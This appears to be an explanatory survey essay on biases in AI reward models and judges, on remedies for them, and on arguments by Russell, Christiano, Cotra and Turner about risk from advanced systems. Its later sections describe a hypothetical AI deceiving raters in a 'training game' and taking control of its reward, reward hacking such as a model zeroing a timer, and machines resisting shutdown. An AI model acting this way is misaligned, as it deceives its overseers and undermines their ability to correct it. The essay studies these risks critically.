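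Researchers have begun to correct biases in LLM judges. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge on rubrics and on pairs of good and bad judgements to reduce biases unrelated to an answer's content. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) locates directions for position and length bias inside a judge and switches them off, but warns that someone could use the same directions to strengthen those biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines AI and human labels in a way that gets better results than simply mixing them.

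Using human labels to correct an AI judge makes sense when the judge has a fault of its own, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. But these labels can't remove a bias that the humans share. *Opening LLM Judges* acknowledges this by treating human labels as a noisy target rather than the truth.

Anthropic now relies on a much longer document, an 84-page constitution for its Claude models that it published in January 2026. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the document explains to Claude the reasons behind the values that Anthropic wants it to follow. These explanations may help a model apply the values sensibly in situations that no rule covers. Relying on such a document also means that a small group of authors can influence a chatbot's behaviour very widely. Their influence is easier to see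 than that of anonymous raters, but readers still can't tell how the document will be interpreted in training.

### Asking more people and offering them more choice

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a reward reflects one group's values, asking a broader group isn't enough to fix it when the answers people can choose from are too similar. For example, some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the chatbot offers only secular replies, people's ratings can't reveal this difference.

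The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked the best of four replies to each. Some replies expressed traditional or secular values, while others emphasised security or self-expression. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English replies were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest scores among the models. The typical person preferred something balanced, so the other 59% didn't necessarily want traditional replies.

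When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one emphasised security 30% of the time. The researchers then asked for all four at once with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", so the model could deliberately make each reply different from the others. The figures rose to 60% and 53%.

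To test how this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the answers to PRISM prompts that best fitted a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models. With independently written training answers, even from 21 different models, the trained models won only about half the time, which means they had learned almost nothing about the value. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time.

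Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, the dataset in which Meta's later audit found the weakest lean towards agreement:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

The raters came from the same five countries as the survey and earned $28–90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They completed training and passed attention tests. For the first prompt in each conversation, they chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply from Llama. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much they disagree about the same replies. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full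 pool isn't representative.

The varied replies may also partly explain the weak lean towards agreement. Replies that differ in their values may not differ much in how far they agree with the user, and almost 70% of the comparisons in the audit were ties on agreement. If so, the low figure would reflect the replies raters had to choose from more than the raters themselves.

The training test shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but it used an AI judge's choices, not the new raters'. It therefore doesn't show that a chatbot trained on Community Alignment would serve more people well. A developer who pools all the choices into one reward would still lose the minority preferences that Siththaranjan and colleagues warned about. The dataset records who chose what, so a developer could avoid this, but someone must decide whether to give each group its own reward or find a compromise.

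### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach leaves the reward as it is and changes how the system uses it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a designer has only certain situations in mind when writing a reward. In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

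Their method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they considered:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \;\propto\; e^{\,k \times V}$$

Here V is the average true reward the robot would earn by following the written reward in those situations, and k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. Because Alice's practice area had no lava, a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that doesn't. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but is confident about dirt and grass.

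The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose a direct route crosses three squares of lava, a detour loses 4 points, and each square of lava might be worth anything from −10 to +10 points. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that used the average would drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible case instead. Crossing the lava could lose 30 points, so the robot takes the detour.

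In simulated grids, robots using this method avoided lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to conflict, which is how a loophole might appear. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the reward used those measurements directly, but less well when the reward relied on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to find a reward based on the raw measurements that would lead to the same behaviour, and work out how uncertain to be about it.

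The drawback of caution is that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. The researchers suggested asking the designer in such cases, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare possible rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. The original method also requires solving many planning problems and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas a chatbot's reward works very differently.

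The method's main limit in dealing with human bias is that it treats the designer's errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work, which would face the problems Shah and colleagues had when they tried to learn people's biases from data. The method could help if a reward worked well for the people its designer had in mind and failed for others. But if the designer checked biased behaviour and approved of it, the method would treat that approval as evidence that the behaviour was wanted.

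### Costs, assumptions and tests compared

| Remedy | Main cost | What someone must know or assume | Test of the resulting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a direction from a reward model | Writing paired examples | Which feature is a bias, and that it can be separated from useful signals | Best-of-64 selection: better with four of five reward models |
| Penalising length | Almost nothing | Which feature to penalise, and by how much | Training: shorter answers, but worse accuracy and overconfidence |
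| Written principles and an AI judge | Writing principles and running the judge | What good behaviour is, and that the judge will interpret it correctly | Training: crowdworkers preferred the result |
| More raters and more varied answers | Thousands of paid raters | Whose values to include and how to combine them | Training on an AI judge's choices: values became much easier to learn |
| Inverse reward design | Repeated planning calculations | Which situations the designer considered, and that errors are random | Simulated robots: less lava crossed |

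The cheapest corrections require the most exact knowledge of the bias, so they suit faults that developers can already name and measure, such as hedging or length. A broader pool of raters is more promising for a prejudice that nobody has noticed, because people who would be harmed by it can object. This costs far more, and it helps only if the prejudice shows in the answers they rate. Written principles work best where people can agree on a standard in advance, but the AI judge that applies them also needs auditing.

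Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their experiments either through paid access to existing models or on a single rented graphics processor, so cost doesn't explain why so few of these trials check the resulting system for new biases.

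## Arguments about the risk from advanced systems

No remedy tested so far removes every error from a reward, so the danger from the remaining errors depends partly on what the trained systems are able to do. A chatbot that flatters people does harm one conversation at a time, and its developer can withdraw it. Several researchers argue that similar errors in far more capable systems could cause people to lose control of their own future. Experiments support these researchers' starting claims about rewards and raters fairly well, but their claims about future systems rest mostly on judgement.

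### A capable machine with the wrong objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known argument. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and build a machine to achieve it. His case against this model runs roughly as follows:

- People can't specify what they want completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world.
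- The machine pursues its objective anyway, including where it differs from what people want.
- A more capable machine achieves its objective more fully and is better at stopping people from interfering.
- So a machine with the wrong objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

The argument holds even if the machine isn't conscious or malicious. It also holds if the people who set the objective aren't prejudiced, since human bias is only one reason they might get it wrong.

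The claim that objectives will be imperfect has strong support. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any difference between a proxy reward and the true one allows reward hacking. But imperfect objectives aren't always disastrous. Four of the nine flawed rewards in Pan and colleagues' experiments did no harm as the networks grew, so Russell goes too far when he writes that imperfect objectives and "a highly competent machine" are enough to ensure catastrophe.

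*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error in a reward model guarantees a policy close to the best possible, but an error that is merely low may not. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, which it overrates by 100 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points, but a policy that found the overrated answer could give it every time. With an average error of 0.0001, the reward model could overrate that answer by at most 1 point. A chatbot can write so many different answers that developers probably can't get the average error low enough to rule out every such mistake.

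Evidence on whether the danger grows with ability is mixed. It grew in the traffic simulation, but not in Gao and colleagues' experiment with language models. Russell (2019) used the example of social media, writing in the New York Times that algorithms that maximise clicks had been disastrous for democracy even though they were relatively simple. The audit of Twitter supports only a weaker claim, that ranking by engagement can favour political posts that people want less.

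Some argue that a capable machine would resist interference because it can't achieve its objective once someone has switched it off. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell expects autonomous robots to try to avoid being switched off. But this reasoning applies only to machines that make plans to achieve their objective, and training on a reward may not produce such a machine.

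Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt suggests that it is doing something unwanted. Human bias makes the learning harder. Russell points out that a machine that assumed chess players were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs an account of how people err, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved it can't learn from behaviour alone.

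### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, expects a slower kind of failure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading people or reducing reported crime, with related goals that are hard to measure, such as helping people work out what is true or preventing crime. Trial and error works well for anything people can measure quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour measurable goals even more than institutions already do.

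People will notice the problem at first and improve their measurements. But Christiano expects the systems to become too complicated for people to correct without help from other systems, which will also have learned to pursue measurable goals. For example, a police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and creating a false sense of security. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and most measurements would look good.

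A rater's approval is one of these easy measurements. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to advice that left them more convinced they had been right in a quarrel. This is a small example of a measurement failing to track what it was supposed to, whereas Christiano's conclusion is about whole societies losing the ability to fix such problems.

So far, people have often managed to fix these errors. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and a new prediction target removed most of the racial bias in the health algorithm when researchers tried it on existing records. These successes are weak evidence against Christiano's argument, because he predicts early successes. His argument depends on the claim that correction will eventually fail, which no current experiment can test. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this outcome is likely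 enough to worry about. It also points out that the argument requires machine learning to favour measurable goals much more strongly than people and their institutions do.

Other critics doubt that the decline would be slow. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the middle ground is unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo problems such as click-maximising feeds, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. In a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Donald Hobson argued that optimising most measurable goals hard enough ends in something monstrous. He saw no sharp line between preventing crime through education and preventing it by rewiring people's brains.

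Christiano conceded in the same discussion that if badly specified goals were the only problem, developers could probably still build systems that avoid killing people. For example, they could train a system to act in ways whose results people would find acceptable on video. Shulman objected that the system might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, though he expected this defence to fail eventually.

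In Christiano's view, a flawed measurement mainly threatens people's ability to steer society. He associates the risk of everyone dying with systems that acquire other aims during training. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes systems that come to seek influence and behave well because doing so gains them influence. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different aims would give a system reasons to seek influence, but training changes systems gradually and might instil good aims before a system is sophisticated enough to scheme.

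Christiano's overall estimates are also judgements. He wrote in 2019 that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average, counting the futures in which nothing goes wrong.

### Raters' errors and the training game

Ajeya Cotra connects raters' biases to loss of control more directly in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex, first to predict and imitate, and then with human feedback on a huge range of tasks until Alex can do scientific research by itself.

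Cotra describes a hypothetical AI system, Alex, whose human raters have blind spots. Whenever Alex knows better than they do, it may score higher by telling them what they already believe. Cotra asks readers to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than by saying so. She thinks it would be very surprising if today's engineers had no similar mistaken beliefs.

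Honesty would therefore score slightly worse than what Cotra calls playing the training game, which means doing whatever looks best to the raters and deceiving them when it pays. While people are in control, this might do little damage. But if many copies of Alex were doing research faster than people could follow, Cotra thinks they could earn more reward by taking control of the reward itself. The steps in her argument have very different kinds of support:

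| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Raters make systematic errors | Experiments with human raters |
| Exploiting those errors sometimes earns more reward than honesty | Experiments in which reward models scored persuasive falsehoods above corrections |
| Training strengthens behaviour that exploits the errors | Controlled experiments, though mild flaws had small effects |
| A capable model learns to serve its grader in general | One o3 training run and two models that had learned to cheat, but no effect in Olmo |
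| Such a model would seize control once it could | Judgement |
| Developers race ahead and take only basic precautions | An assumption that Cotra doesn't claim is true |

How strongly training favours the training game depends on how often deception increases reward. Suppose it adds 1 point on one task in 100 and makes no difference on the others, so its average advantage is 0.01 points. If honesty and the training game are treated as two complete strategies, the reweighting formula for RLHF implies that training at strength 4 would raise the odds of the training game by only about 4%. Longer training with a weaker penalty would have a larger effect, and a model could also learn to deceive only on the tasks where doing so increases reward.

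Better raters would reduce the advantage that the training game has over honesty, but Cotra replies that a very capable model would look for mistakes the new raters still made. Even if it found none, honesty would only earn as much as the training game, so the model would gain no reward by preferring honesty. This is a good argument that better ratings would not guarantee honesty. But when the two strategies earn nearly the same reward, a model's starting habits matter a great deal, and a model that starts out honest might stay that way.

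Cotra is similarly pessimistic about warning signs. If Magma caught Alex trying to take control, it could give the attempt a large negative reward. This might teach Alex not to seek control, or to wait until it was sure of success. Both lessons would produce good behaviour in later tests. Cotra accepts that people with opposite views could therefore keep citing the same evidence for years. She also says she isn't confident even in her narrow claim about what happens without special precautions.

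### Whether a reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputes the idea that training a system on a reward makes it want the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a developer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has learned to tidy up, not to seek button presses.

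Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make that their main goal. Cotra uses the same comparison but reaches a gloomier conclusion. She accepts that Alex might end up with a mixture of strange motives instead of a desire for reward, but argues that nearly all of them would be easier to satisfy without people in charge. Turner's objection therefore weakens the argument that a system would seize control of its reward, but doesn't rule out a takeover for some other reason. Nor does it show that systems won't inherit human biases, because a reward that favours flattery strengthens flattering habits whether or not the system cares about reward.

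Experimental evidence supports Turner's general point. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Turner admitted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Such models have already learned about reward from text, so training can strengthen any reasoning about it. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he now considers reward-seeking more likely for this reason, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it a system's main aim. He argues that most reward hacking is completing tasks in unintended ways, such as writing the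 expected answers to tests into a program. A commenter on the post offered a possible counterexample, in which a model told to make a program run faster changed the timer to show zero.

The o3 experiments fall between the two positions. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, so beliefs about reward clearly influenced their behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. Turner's stricter definition requires a system to reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. The checkpoint that ignored a request for an odd number came close to meeting this definition, but one example doesn't establish a reliable preference.

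### What pretraining and better understanding change

Another objection is that most of a model's values come from pretraining, so errors in the reward matter less than these arguments imply. Christian and colleagues found that even reward models inherit values from their base models. If a model learns ordinary decency as well as prejudice from human writing, a modest amount of training on flawed ratings might not remove that decency.

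This objection is strong against the claim that raters cause every bias, but weaker against Cotra's argument, which only requires the reward to favour a strategy of pleasing raters, not to supply the model's values. The o3 checkpoints came from a single training run, so pretraining can't explain why the later ones sided more with the grader. Pretraining might even make the problem worse. Turner suggests that models may learn from their training text that clever AIs always chase reward, and then act as they expect a clever AI to act.

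Optimists also point out that more capable models understand people's intentions better. A chatbot that knows what a user means is less likely to take a request too literally, and this has made many ordinary failures rarer. It also weakens the old argument that a machine might cause disaster by misunderstanding a simple instruction.

However, a system can know what people want without acting on it. Cotra expects Alex to understand its raters, including their biases, well enough to exploit them. The o3 results are also hard to explain by a lack of understanding, because the synthetic documents stated what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted. But OpenAI's newest models cheat very little on Gray Swan's test, so greater ability doesn't always bring more exploitation. Better understanding makes it easier for a model both to serve people well and to deceive them skilfully, and training affects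 which it learns to do.

### How one set of values could become hard to revise

A biased system could also do lasting harm without deceiving anyone or seizing power. If hundreds of millions of people take advice from a few models, those models' values may influence what people believe. People's writing and ratings then help train the next models. Developers also use existing models to judge the outputs of new ones during training, which can pass the values on directly. Each generation of models could make the values more common and leave fewer people who could recognise them as mistaken.

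Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn the first part of this loop into mathematics. An AI system and its users all try to estimate some unknown quantity. The users make their own measurements, and the AI system combines what they believe and reports the result back to them. The users don't realise that its report contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again. With n users, beliefs lock in to a false value when

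$$n \times \lambda_1 \times \lambda_2 > 1$$

where λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI system's.

For example, with 100 users and weights of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each pass through the feedback loop multiplies the weight of the evidence by four, so random errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything learned later. With weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the repeated evidence loses weight with each pass and users can still find the truth.

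Whether having many users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the AI system combines their beliefs. If it gives each of its n users a weight of 1/n, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also list forces the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people. The model starts with random errors, so it shows how a mistake could become permanent but not whether a particular prejudice would.

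Their other evidence is suggestive. In a simulation, 100 AI agents with different opinions about topics such as population decline repeatedly consulted an authority whose only information was the agents' own beliefs. After 200 rounds in one run, the agents' opinions had nearly converged, but the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of concepts in users' messages sometimes dropped suddenly after the release of a new model and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose. A new model may also change what people use a chatbot for, so the drops don't show that users' beliefs became more alike.

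Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that this kind of loop is already making social bias worse. They cite hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased AI system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They expect such decisions to end up in the data that train later models. There is evidence for several of these steps, but they cite no experiment that follows a bias through the whole loop. A rise in bias from one model to the next could also come from changes in size or training.

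AI judges can pass biases more directly from one model to the next. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that models trained on AI judges' scores inherit the judges' biases, and that combining several judges doesn't remove a bias they share. Discarding answers on which the judges disagree can make the problem worse, because one judge may have detected a danger that the others missed. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) partly addresses this with a method that guarantees a limit on the average effect of any measurable bias. The resulting rankings had a correlation of 61–99% with the original ones. But someone still has to measure the bias, which is unlikely if everyone involved takes the value behind it for granted.

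The values of today's AI systems don't look permanent. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and models from different developers still lean towards different values. The risk of biases becoming permanent would be greater if developers came to rely on the same few models as judges, or deliberately protected a system's values from change. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, raised the second possibility in reply to Christiano. A safeguard that stops people from corrupting an AI system's values could also stop others from correcting those values.

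### Present discrimination and future loss of control

Some people think inherited human bias is less dangerous than goals that are foreign to people, because it is a familiar harm. Cotra gives a good reason for this view. If the training game led only to white lies, flattery and neglect of things that raters can't see, she writes, it wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence. Societies survive even though students, advertisers and politicians behave like this all the time.

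But human values have also supported slavery, so a value isn't safe merely because people once held it. Widespread use of one model can also make a prejudice harder to avoid. A job applicant who meets one prejudiced employer can apply to another, but if every employer uses the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason. Cotra's main concern is that a model could learn unfamiliar strategies for exploiting raters' ordinary human biases.

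Researchers disagree about which harm to prioritise. Marin-Llobet and colleagues focus on discrimination because people already use language models to screen job applicants, give medical advice and inform lending decisions. Russell lists bias among the present concerns about AI, then sets it aside to discuss machines that could take control. Cotra expects ordinary safety training to remove most problems such as prejudiced speech, and worries that this success would make companies too confident that their systems won't take over.

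Cotra's optimism about prejudice was only partly right. Training has made openly prejudiced answers rarer, but it did not remove the covert dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. This supports her broader claim that training mainly corrects what raters can detect.

Discrimination by AI systems and loss of human control over them share a mechanism, in that training rewards behaviour that looks good and leaves hidden faults in place. But covert prejudice can survive training without any plan to deceive, and may come directly from pretraining. A takeover also requires a system that makes long-term plans, has aims that conflict with people's, and gets an opportunity to act on those aims. Raters would still be unable to judge difficult work if the reward contained no social prejudice, and a system that never sought power could still discriminate.

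Bias and the risk of AI takeover need partly different remedies. Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register of biases, limits on the use of biased models in high-stakes decisions, a tax that rises with bias, and shared legal liability. They also suggest that new models should be no more biased than earlier ones. These rules suit harms that investigators can measure and courts can compensate. They would do little to stop a system that behaved well until it could take control. Someone denied a loan by a biased model, meanwhile, would get little help from precautions against takeover.

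The evidence about rewards can't show whether present discrimination or loss of control deserves more effort. Discrimination is better documented, while loss of control would be far worse but depends on steps that nobody has observed together. The choice depends on how likely those steps seem and how much weight one gives to future people. Some research would help with both problems. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want access to models saved at successive stages of training so that they can separate the effects of pretraining from those of human feedback. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing such models for reward-seeking. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, developers have begun to give deeper access to other safety evaluators but not to researchers who study bias.
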